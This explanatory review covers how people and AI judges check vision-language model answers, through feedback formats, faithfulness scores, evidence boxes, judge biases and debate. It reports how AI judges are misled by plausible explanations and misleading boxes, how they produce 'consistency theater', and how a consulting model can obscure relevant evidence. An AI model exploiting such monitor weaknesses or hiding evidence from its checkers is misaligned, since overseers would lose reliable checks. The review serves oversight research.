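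*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, a 2026 experiment by Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, tested how much longer a correction takes and whether people keep up the effort. Participants watched short video clips and checked a one-sentence description of each. One group answered yes or no, another marked the wrong words, a third replaced the wrong words, and a fourth wrote whatever they liked. Each person had 30 minutes for up to 100 clips. Half the descriptions were correct, a quarter had one error, 15% had two and 10% were entirely wrong.

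The participants volunteered in return for extra credit, and their median age was 20. The researchers excluded 13 people whose average quality score was below 60% and analyzed the remaining 136.

As expected, yes-or-no answers were fastest, followed by marking words. Correcting words and writing freely took longest, with no clear difference between them. All groups sped up, mostly after the first 25 clips. Shahriari and colleagues measured effort by response time and did not use a workload questionnaire, so faster responses could reflect practice, boredom or both.

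Free text had the highest quality scores overall, and the other three methods did not differ significantly. But the score measures accuracy differently depending on the method. For example, the description "Person carries bags of books up the stairs" has four parts (person, action, object and place), and the object is wrong if the person is carrying paper towels. A participant who overlooks the mistake scores 0 with the yes-or-no method. With any of the others, the same participant scores 3/4 for leaving the three correct parts alone. People who corrected words or wrote freely could also score above 1 by adding accurate details. Free text may therefore have produced more information without catching more errors.

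The change over time is more informative because it compares each method with itself. Quality held up for the first three quarters of the session and fell in the last quarter. Free text fell the most and ended below both marking and correcting words. By then, people were also writing free text faster than others were correcting words, which suggests they were giving less detail or taking less care. Preference raters may work for hours, so a half-hour session may understate the decline, although paid raters could have more reason to persist.

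The main analysis left out clips with correct descriptions, so it gives little evidence of how often people "corrected" a description that was already right. The overall patterns were the same when the researchers included those clips.

They then used each kind of feedback to train two video models to decide whether a description was accurate. They also had a language model turn the shorter kinds of feedback into full sentences, to see whether these could replace free text written by people. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

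| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, feedback rewritten by AI | Video-LLaVA | Video-LLaVA, feedback rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | – | 40 | – |
| Yes or no | 80 | 78 | 65 | 26 |
| Wrong words marked | 80 | 76 | 57 | 39 |
| Wrong words corrected | 84 | 85 | 68 | 82 |
| Free text | 90 | – | 75 | – |

Without rewriting, free-text answers gave the best results, but yes-or-no answers gave much of the benefit and took far less time. Rewriting helped only when people had supplied the correction themselves. Because a "no" alone doesn't show what was wrong, the language model often produced a plausible but made-up correction. A developer who uses an AI to expand raters' votes into reasons could introduce the same kind of error.

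These accuracies are weak evidence about what a model would learn to recognize visually. The prompt included the participant's feedback, so a model could often answer from the participant's "no" without using the video. The test set also came from only 10 clips. For preference rating, the more useful result is probably that a separate question about correctness takes little time to answer. Raters could answer it alongside the usual choice between answers, as they did for Multimodal RewardBench.

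### Scores for people who can't see the image

A blind person who asks about a photograph may have only the model's explanation to judge the answer by. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two automatic scores could help people in that position decide when to believe an answer.

Visual fidelity measures how much of the explanation matches the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, written so that "yes" confirms a detail, and then answers them by looking at the image. If there are *K* questions, the score is

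$$S_{\text{VF}} = \frac{\text{number of "yes" answers}}{K}$$

Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. GPT-4o hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation and rewrites each possible answer as a statement. Another model estimates the probability *p* that the explanation supports each statement. If *a*₀ is the answer the model gave, the score is

$$S_{\text{Contr}} = \frac{p(a_0)}{\sum_j p(a_j)}$$

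where the sum covers all the possible answers, including *a*₀.

In one example, a model is asked what time of day a photograph shows. The options are morning, noon, afternoon and dawn, and the right answer is afternoon. The model answers "noon" and mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. Only half of the details pass the check, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports noon with a probability of 0.98, afternoon with 0.72, morning with 0.01 and dawn with almost zero. Contrastiveness is therefore 0.98/(0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01), or 0.57. It is low because the explanation omits the time on the clock, which would have settled the question. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29. The same explanation scored between 0.88 and 1 on three existing measures that ignore the image.

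For the user study, He and colleagues took 100 questions from each of two collections. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions that require common sense, and VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. LLaVA-1.5 had answered half of the questions wrongly. In each condition, 30 people made 300 judgments per collection, or ten each. They saw the question, the answer, the explanation and, in most conditions, one or both scores, but never the image. They could mark the answer correct or incorrect, or say they were unsure.

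On A-OKVQA, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. Over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) fell by 15.4 points, and rejection of right answers fell by 5.3 points. Either score alone reduced over-reliance by only about 2 to 4 points. The real scores also worked better than random numbers, so the benefit did not come merely from seeing a number. These figures exclude "unsure" responses, so some of the gain could come from differences in which questions people declined to judge.

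People did about equally well whether the researchers labelled the same number as visual fidelity, contrastiveness or general AI confidence. They seem to have followed the number without thinking much about what it measured, which is a problem when the number is wrong. Experts judged that GPT-4o had answered 95% of the checking questions correctly, but if errors are independent, an explanation with four such questions has a 19% chance of at least one wrong answer.

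The scores were less closely linked to correctness on VizWiz than on A-OKVQA. For LLaVA-1.5, right answers had an average product score 0.32 higher than wrong ones on A-OKVQA, but only 0.17 higher on VizWiz. For GPT-4o, the gap was 0.27 on A-OKVQA and −0.08 on VizWiz, where its "wrong" answers scored slightly higher on average than its right ones.

Much of GPT-4o's result is due to the answer key. For one photograph, the key lists "tall buildings", so GPT-4o's correct answer, "downtown Toronto", was marked wrong. An expert reviewed 20 answers from each model that had high visual fidelity but were marked wrong, and found that 12 of GPT-4o's and 3 of LLaVA-1.5's were valid. The key therefore explains less of the drop for LLaVA-1.5, the model in the user study.

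VizWiz also has no answer options, so GPT-4o generated the alternatives for the contrastiveness score, with access to the correct answer. A real user's system would not have that access. Even so, the scores improved people's accuracy on VizWiz too, and reduced over-reliance.

### If the rater can look

People who can't see the image can judge an answer only by its wording and the score. A rater who has the image on screen but never looks at it is in much the same position, so the study is fairly good evidence that a score could help that rater reject more wrong answers. A rater who does look has less to gain from a score. Participants in the study by Sieker and colleagues, who could see the pictures, marked about 90% of wrong answers as wrong without one. But their task was simple, so raters of long answers may have more room to improve.

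A score could also change whether the rater looks at the picture at all. In the earlier calculation, looking is worthwhile when *q*, the chance that it changes the verdict, is high enough. A low score raises *q* and a high score lowers it, so reliable scores would direct raters to the pictures that most need checking. But if GPT-4o has made the same mistake as the model it is checking, it will tend to score the wrong answer highly, which gives raters a reason to skip that picture.

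Raters who can see the image may do better with a description than with a number. In another condition, people saw which visual details GPT-4o had and had not confirmed. They couldn't check the details themselves, but this description improved their accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with the visual fidelity number. A rater with the image could start by checking an unconfirmed detail, such as the color of a laptop. A description of the contrastiveness score made people less accurate than the number did.

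The obvious experiment would show the image to one group of raters and withhold it from another, testing each group with and without scores. It should include wrong answers with high scores, because those would show whether raters look at the image but trust the score over what they see, or stop looking at the image.

### Boxes around the evidence

Visual source attribution draws a box around the part of an image that supports an answer, so the rater doesn't have to search for it. In *VISA* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model reads screenshots of documents, then writes an answer and the coordinates of the box. The researchers count a box as correct if its overlap with the reference box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

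In *Chain of Evidence*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) extended the method to questions that need evidence from several pages. Their model chooses among five candidate pages and draws a box for each step of its reasoning. They count a box as right if it has a smaller overlap than Ma and colleagues require, or if its center falls inside the right region, but the model must also pick the right page. The table shows the percentages of right answers and right boxes in both projects.

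| Material | Model | Right answers | Right boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, single page (2024) | Qwen2-VL-72B, not trained for the task | 60.4 | 1.5 |
| Wikipedia, single page (2024) | VISA-7B, trained for the task | 65.2 | 54.2 |
| Wikipedia, several pages (2026) | GPT-5, not trained for the task | 81.2 | 31.7 |
| Wikipedia, several pages (2026) | Chain of Evidence 8B, trained for the task | 82.3 | 80.4 |
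| Presentation slides (2026) | GPT-5, not trained for the task | 58.5 | 34.1 |
| Presentation slides (2026) | Chain of Evidence 8B, trained for the task | 58.8 | 61.0 |

A model can answer well and still point to the wrong evidence. GPT-5 answered almost as well as the specialized model but put its boxes in the wrong place about two thirds of the time. Results from two other 2026 benchmarks support this. In *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), the best model without special training had box scores (F1) between 31 and 57 out of 100, depending on the dataset. It got both the answer and the box right for only 25% of questions on average, compared with 37% for the best model the researchers trained for the task. *CiteVQA* (2026) tested 20 models on long documents and found that the best scored 76.0 for answers and evidence together, while leading open models scored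 below 25.

All four projects used documents, where the evidence is usually a paragraph, table or chart. Photographs have some of the same advantages. If a model draws a box around a black laptop to support the word "silver", the rater can see at once that the claim is false. Invented objects are harder to catch, because no box would be right. A box around an empty patch of table could alert the rater, but a box around a blurry shape might seem to confirm the claim. Boxes also can't show what an answer left out, and they may lead raters to overlook the rest of the picture.

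None of these four projects appears to have tested whether boxes help people check answers. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) did, using a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an AI's answer on a web page. The extension highlights text and draws boxes or arrows on maps, charts and images. Each of 92 participants did eight tasks, with and without the highlights, and the AI's answer was sometimes wrong. The highlights raised accuracy from 65% to 77% and cut the average time from 73 seconds to 67.

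With highlights, accuracy on tasks with visual evidence rose from 63% to 74%, and time fell from 87 seconds to 78. If half the tasks used text evidence, as the design suggests, accuracy on those rose from about 67% to 80%, and time fell from about 59 seconds to 56. On these estimates, people without highlights took about 50% longer to check visual evidence than text, but were only about four points less accurate. This is one of the few experiments to compare the two. However, the questions and pages also differed, so the pictures may not explain the extra time.

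The highlights helped about equally with both types, and they improved accuracy more than speed. People may have used the time they saved on searching to look at the evidence more carefully. But these averages combine the AI's right and wrong answers. Average accuracy could rise even if a box around the wrong evidence made people more willing to accept a wrong answer, as long as the highlights helped enough with the right ones.

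## Tests of AI judges and debate as substitutes for direct checking

Scalable oversight studies how to supervise AI on work that people cannot reliably check unaided. Most of this research concerns systems that know more than their supervisors. Raters checking answers about images have a simpler problem. Anyone can see that a laptop is black, but few raters have time to compare every claim in two long answers with a photograph. The same methods might still help. An AI judge, a model that compares or scores other models' answers, could check all the claims without fatigue. Alternatively, two models could argue for opposing answers in front of the rater. In the cat example, the model defending the plainer description would have an incentive to point out that the laptop isn't silver, and the rater would only have to check the laptop's color.

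### Judges that hardly need the picture

An AI judge may take the same shortcuts as a hurried rater. Zou and colleagues measured this with an image reliance score, which is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. Accuracy here means agreement with a human label. They tested six judges on VL-RewardBench and on the benchmark from *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Seeing the image raised accuracy by about 4 points at most, and two judges did slightly worse with it on one benchmark. GPT-4o scored 61.1% on VL-RewardBench with the images and 57.9% without them.

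The second measure, informativeness bias, tests whether judges favor the answer that offers more information beyond a minimal reply, whether or not that information is true. The researchers had GPT-4o read each pair without the image and pick the more informative answer. People agreed with more than 90% of a sample of its picks. The bias is a judge's accuracy when the human label favors the more informative answer, minus its accuracy when the label favors the less informative one. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, four judges had biases between 40.6 and 59.0 points, while LLaVA-1.6-34B had a bias of 60.2 points and Phi-4-multimodal only 29.5.

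GPT-4o's accuracy fell 59 points, from 85% when people preferred the more informative answer to 26% when they preferred the less informative one, because it still chose the more informative answer in 74% of those cases. Its overall accuracy was still 66% because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs. On a balanced mix of the two kinds of pairs, judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, not much better than guessing.

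Length explains only part of the bias. The researchers padded the shorter answers with repetition until both were within five words of each other, and a bias of 26 to 45.5 points remained. Misreading the image doesn't fully explain the bias either. In the park bench example, the model chose the invented park name as a judge, but when asked directly, it answered that the image doesn't show a name. It could have caught the error, but as a judge it either didn't check for it or gave it too little weight.

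These results don't show that people do better than AI judges, because Zou and colleagues treat the human labels as correct. People therefore score 100% on both kinds of pair and have zero bias by definition. If a rater wrongly preferred a lively description with a silver laptop, the study would count that pair as one where the more informative answer was better, and would mark a judge that caught the error as wrong.

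The researchers first corrected the labels they found wrong, and some of their examples look like mistakes made by people who favor detail. One is the count of 27 flags. In another, both answers say to push a red car to the left, and the label favors the longer one, which gives as its reason that the flag is to the right of the car. The labels in the other benchmark came from six of its own authors, who were told to disregard length and are not typical raters. People may also prefer a short answer because it is concise. When a label reflects that preference, a judge that chooses the longer answer has not overlooked anything.

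To compare people with judges, a researcher would need ordinary raters' choices and an independent answer key, split by informativeness in the same way.

### When a verdict doesn't follow the picture

Another way to test whether a judge uses an image is to edit the image. Suppose an answer says that the laptop in a photograph is silver, and the judge rejects the answer. A researcher then recolors the laptop silver. If the judge still rejects the answer, it does not seem to be using the image.

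Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) argue in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that an AI judge whose verdict stays the same after an image is edited may have looked at the image but been unable to make out the edit. They define a grounding score as the share of verdicts that change when the researcher edits the image's content, minus the share that change when the researcher only re-encodes the image. A judge that never uses the image scores 0, but a judge that can't resolve the changed detail could also score 0.

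Their separate test uses the original image. The judge scores two versions of a piece of reasoning, one correct and one with a single false visual detail that sounds equally plausible. The detection rate is how often the correct version gets the higher score. A judge that ignores the image can't be expected to exceed 50%, so a higher rate is evidence that it uses the image. Under the researchers' assumptions, the two tests together also show how much less accurately the judge reads the edited detail than the original:

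$$\text{edit-miss rate} = (\text{detection rate} - \text{grounding score}) - \text{instability}$$

Instability is the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges tested, averaged a detection rate of 0.87, a grounding score of 0.70 and an instability of about 0.03, which gives an edit-miss rate of 0.14.

The researchers ran each judge on four datasets. In 6 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the grounding score was below 0.2 although the detection rate was above 50%, so an auditor who relied on the grounding score alone might have wrongly discarded the judge. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every false detail in 22 science questions but had a grounding score of zero. This case is weaker evidence because a follow-up experiment found that, on this dataset, the cutoff between accepting and rejecting hid changes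 in the judges' underlying scores. The edits may therefore have changed the model's underlying score without changing its verdict.

Zou and colleagues removed images instead of editing them, so the argument about invisible edits doesn't directly apply to their finding. Khanbayov and Kurban object to removal for a different reason, that a judge may react to the lack of any image. The four commercial judges they tested changed their verdicts on 77% of items when the image was blank, but on only 57% when it was the wrong image.

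The two sets of results are compatible. Khanbayov and Kurban's detection test uses texts that differ in one visual detail, so nothing else favors the false version. In Zou and colleagues' pairs, the false answer is often the more detailed one. A judge could pass the first test and still pick the silver laptop answer in the second. Seven of the nine judges weren't especially good at the first test either, with average detection rates between 0.48 and 0.65, though ties count against a judge in these figures.

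### Making a judge check each claim

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH, in which the judge corrects the answers before comparing them. It has three steps.

1. The judge checks each answer against the image and fixes or removes whatever the image doesn't support. In one example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, the anchor, which keeps all the true details from both.
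3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

For the cat photograph, the anchor should state that the laptop is black, which directly contradicts "silver". Simpler references don't reliably do this. When GPT-4o first wrote its own answer to use as the reference, it did better on pairs where the less informative answer should win (from 26.3% to 31.8%) but worse on the others (from 85.3% to 80.7%), because it rejected true details that its own answer had left out. General captions could instead lead the judge to accept false details. If a caption didn't mention whether a park's name was visible, the judge had nothing to check the name against.

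The table shows accuracy on Chen and colleagues' benchmark before and after BIRCH.

| Judge | More informative answer should win | Less informative answer should win | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 66.5 → 75.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 65.3 → 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 66.9 → 73.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 59.2 → 63.1 |

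BIRCH raised accuracy by about 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight judges and both benchmarks. It roughly doubled the time per pair for one judge, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds, still far less than the 65 seconds human verifiers needed for VL-RewardBench. But even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong more often than right when the less informative answer should have won. A judge can also copy an error from an answer into the anchor. In one case, the anchor repeated an answer's figure of 5.2 million when the correct figure was 5,200 million.

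Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, trained a judge to work in a similar order. It describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, checks them against its description, evaluates the answers and then scores them. It starts with the images because vision-language models pay less attention to images as they write more text, so a judge that reasons at length before describing the images may hardly use them. More reasoning doesn't help by itself. In Chen and colleagues' earlier tests, extra reasoning steps lowered GPT-4V's agreement with people from 81% to 73% on pairs without ties.

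Telling an untrained model to follow this order raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% at judging edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% at judging visual reasoning. With 500 pairs per task, the second gain could be due to chance. Training helped much more than instructions, and the researchers did it by rewarding the model for correct verdicts. They also rewarded it for reversing its preference when they swapped the two answers, because it had been choosing the first answer about twice as often as the second.

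They report these scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a newer and broader benchmark than its namesake.

| Judge | All four tasks | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 51.9% |
| MJ1's base model | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| MJ1 | 77.0% | 76.4% |

MJ1 uses only three billion parameters at a time, so matching Gemini 3 Pro is impressive. But its overall lead is within the margin of error, and it trails on visual reasoning, the task closest to rating written answers about a picture. The other three tasks involve images that a model generated or edited. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a human score of over 90% on this benchmark. Because the benchmark's labels are human preferences, that score means people agree with one another more than AI judges agree with them. It doesn't directly measure how many false claims people catch.

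Kumar and colleagues also warn of "consistency theater", in which a judge model writes observations and verdicts that fit together but have nothing to do with the image. As evidence against this, they report that the untrained model's accuracy fell to near chance when they gave it blank or mismatched images.

### Judges and plausible explanations

The most recent tests use newer judges and a different way of misleading them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 judges decide whether short answers about medical images, charts and other pictures were correct. The judges always saw the image. The answers stayed the same, but some came with a supporting explanation written by a model.

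| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, without → with a plain explanation | Right answers rejected, without → with a plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% → 67.7% | 9.5% → 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% → 27.1% | 9.5% → 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% → 38.5% | 22.6% → 16.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4% → 29.7% | 23.3% → 12.6% |

On average, explanations made judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. In signal detection terms, their response criterion shifted, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, though Luna also accepted more wrong answers on a separate set of questions. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the drop in detected errors. Deliberately persuasive arguments, written with 41 techniques, did no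 more harm than plain explanations.

These rejection rates are low partly because the questions were hard. On a set of easy questions, which the AI judges answered correctly 93% of the time, they rejected 84% of wrong answers shown without explanations and 77% of those shown with persuasive ones. People in the study by Sieker and colleagues caught about 90% of wrong answers with or without explanations. This hints that people who are asked whether an answer is correct may resist explanations better than AI judges do. But the explanations in that study came from much weaker models and often plainly contradicted the picture, so people might do worse with explanations from newer models.

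Cai and colleagues also tested boxes similar to those that some tools draw around evidence. On questions about objects in photographs, AI judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without explanations and 57.5% with them. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, the rate fell to 50.3%. The box correctly marked the named object, but that object wasn't the answer to the question. A box can evidently make a wrong answer more convincing, at least to an AI.

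Asking judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, made them reject more wrong answers on average, but the effect varied widely. Instructions to be conservative raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1 point.

### Debate before a judge that cannot see

An AI judge that checks an image itself can miss evidence, whereas a judge in a debate relies on other models to find it. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two vision-language models that saw an image argued before a language model that could only read text. Four open models of about seven billion parameters took turns as debaters. The questions came from the benchmarks MME (yes-or-no questions about perception and cognition), MMMU (college-level questions), and MathVista (mathematical reasoning about images).

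Both models first answered the question, and they debated only if their answers differed. Each defended its answer over two rounds and also described the image. The judge listed each side's premises, rated them for relevance, acceptability and credibility, checked whether they fitted that side's description, and then chose an answer. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer and the judge asks it questions.

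The table shows the percentage of right answers on the questions where each model disagreed with another.

| Model | Alone | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 60.5 | 59.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 58.6 | 55.3 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 59.3 | 46.5 |

Some of these gains come from choosing questions on which two models disagree. At least one model is wrong on each of these questions, so their accuracy is bound to be low. Going by the average of the first column, picking one of the two answers at random would be right about 42% of the time, which would already be an 11-point gain for Molmo-O. The debates did much better, at about 59%, so the judge learned something from them. Always trusting Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest debater, is a harder baseline to beat. It would give 55.0% accuracy on the questions where Qwen2.5-VL disagreed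 with another model, and debate raised that to 60.5%.

Judging by the number of debates, models disagreed on about 38% of questions on average. A gain of 5.5 points on 38% of questions is about 2 points overall, and probably less for Qwen2.5-VL, which disagreed with others less often than the weaker models did. The method does not help with the remaining questions, including those where both models give the same wrong answer.

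It is also unclear how much the arguments contributed. The judge couldn't see the images, but it had 32 billion parameters and special training in reasoning, so it may have solved some of the mathematics from the descriptions alone. Testing a judge with both descriptions but no arguments would have helped to settle this. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge, which can't check either account against the image.

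They also trained models on the judge's written reasoning. On benchmarks left out of the training, average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 63.2% to 67.5% for LLaVA-OneVision. Training on reasoning from consultancy lowered LLaVA-1.5's average to 43.4%. Debate can therefore supply useful training data without human labels, at least for questions with fixed answer options. Image descriptions, such as a description of a cat, have no such options, and two descriptions can conflict on many details at once.

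### Quotations that a picture can't supply

No people took part in those image debates. The best evidence that debate helps human judges comes from debates about text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds.

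| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the stories got 89% of a similar set of hard questions right, so debate worked almost as well as reading them. The raters weren't typical, though, because the researchers trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

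When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Ordinary preference training is more like consultancy, since the model is rewarded for convincing a rater and nobody argues the other side. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of people's errors in an earlier consultancy experiment occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A model describing a photograph can do this by not drawing attention to a relevant object, such as a laptop.

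The debaters in the story experiment could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that these quotations seem to have mattered more than the arguments, because judges in one of Khan and colleagues' tests did even better with the quotations alone. A photograph can't be quoted, so the image debates used descriptions instead, but nobody verified them.

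The closest visual equivalent of a quotation from a story would be a crop that software cuts directly from the photograph. A crop of a laptop, for example, would settle a dispute about the laptop's color. Crops would be less useful for checking a claim that an object is absent, and a debater could choose a misleading crop, just as one can quote a story out of context.

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, using only AI judges. Debate did better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't read a source text, but it helped little or not at all when judges and debaters had the same information. On the one task that used images, which came from MMMU and were visible to the judge, debate did not differ significantly from letting the judge answer alone (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues report in the main text that consultancy was significantly worse than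 both, although an appendix suggests that its difference from debate was not significant.

In that experiment, the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was both judge and debater, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters, and they could see little that it couldn't. A rater with the image on screen can see it too, but a hurried rater might gain more from debate than that judge, because an opposing debater could point out a detail that the rater had no time to look for.

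But a judge can still choose the wrong answer after a debater points out the error. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic problems that the judge got wrong after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. A rater could similarly read an objection about the laptop and still prefer the livelier description.

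### Mistakes that no model disputes

The case for these methods is strongest for errors that raters could see but don't look for. An AI judge can examine every claim in every answer, and a debate can direct a rater to the claim that matters. If raters catch 30% of false claims and a judge catches 70%, replacing the raters with the judge would cut the share that goes undetected from 70% to 30%. The break-even error rate, at which extra claims no longer bring a net benefit, would fall from 33% to 14%.

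That advantage may not last if the judge and the model it judges have the same blind spots. If they share training data, or one is a copy of the other, both may mistakenly report a silver laptop. In HalDec-Bench, AI detectors already had more trouble identifying the errors of stronger models. As training removes the errors that the judge catches, its 70% catch rate would fall even if the judge stayed the same. Debate has a similar weakness, because two models that agree on a false claim won't dispute it.

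Adding a second AI judge from a different developer should help, but only with errors the two don't share. People are useful as a check because their mistakes are likely to differ from a model's. For example, a person may skip counting the flags in an image, but is unlikely to look at a black laptop and mistake it for a silver one.

Human spot checks would therefore have to cover claims that no model questioned, because checking only disputed claims, though less work, would miss mistakes the models share. The checks should include counts, positions, small objects and anything both answers left out. Checkers should decide before they see the judge's verdict or explanation, in case a plausible explanation sways them too. They should also check a few of the judge's rejections, because a judge that rejects true details would train a model to leave them out.

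Quick human checks could make an AI judge look better than it is. Suppose a set of answers contains 20 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and that the judge and a human checker each catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The checker finds 20 errors, of which the judge will have caught about 16, for an apparent catch rate of 82%. The judge's true rate is 50%. The estimate is too high because the checker also missed most of the errors that the judge missed. To find the subtle errors and measure the judge properly, checkers would have to compare each claim with the picture, which takes far more time than raters usually get.
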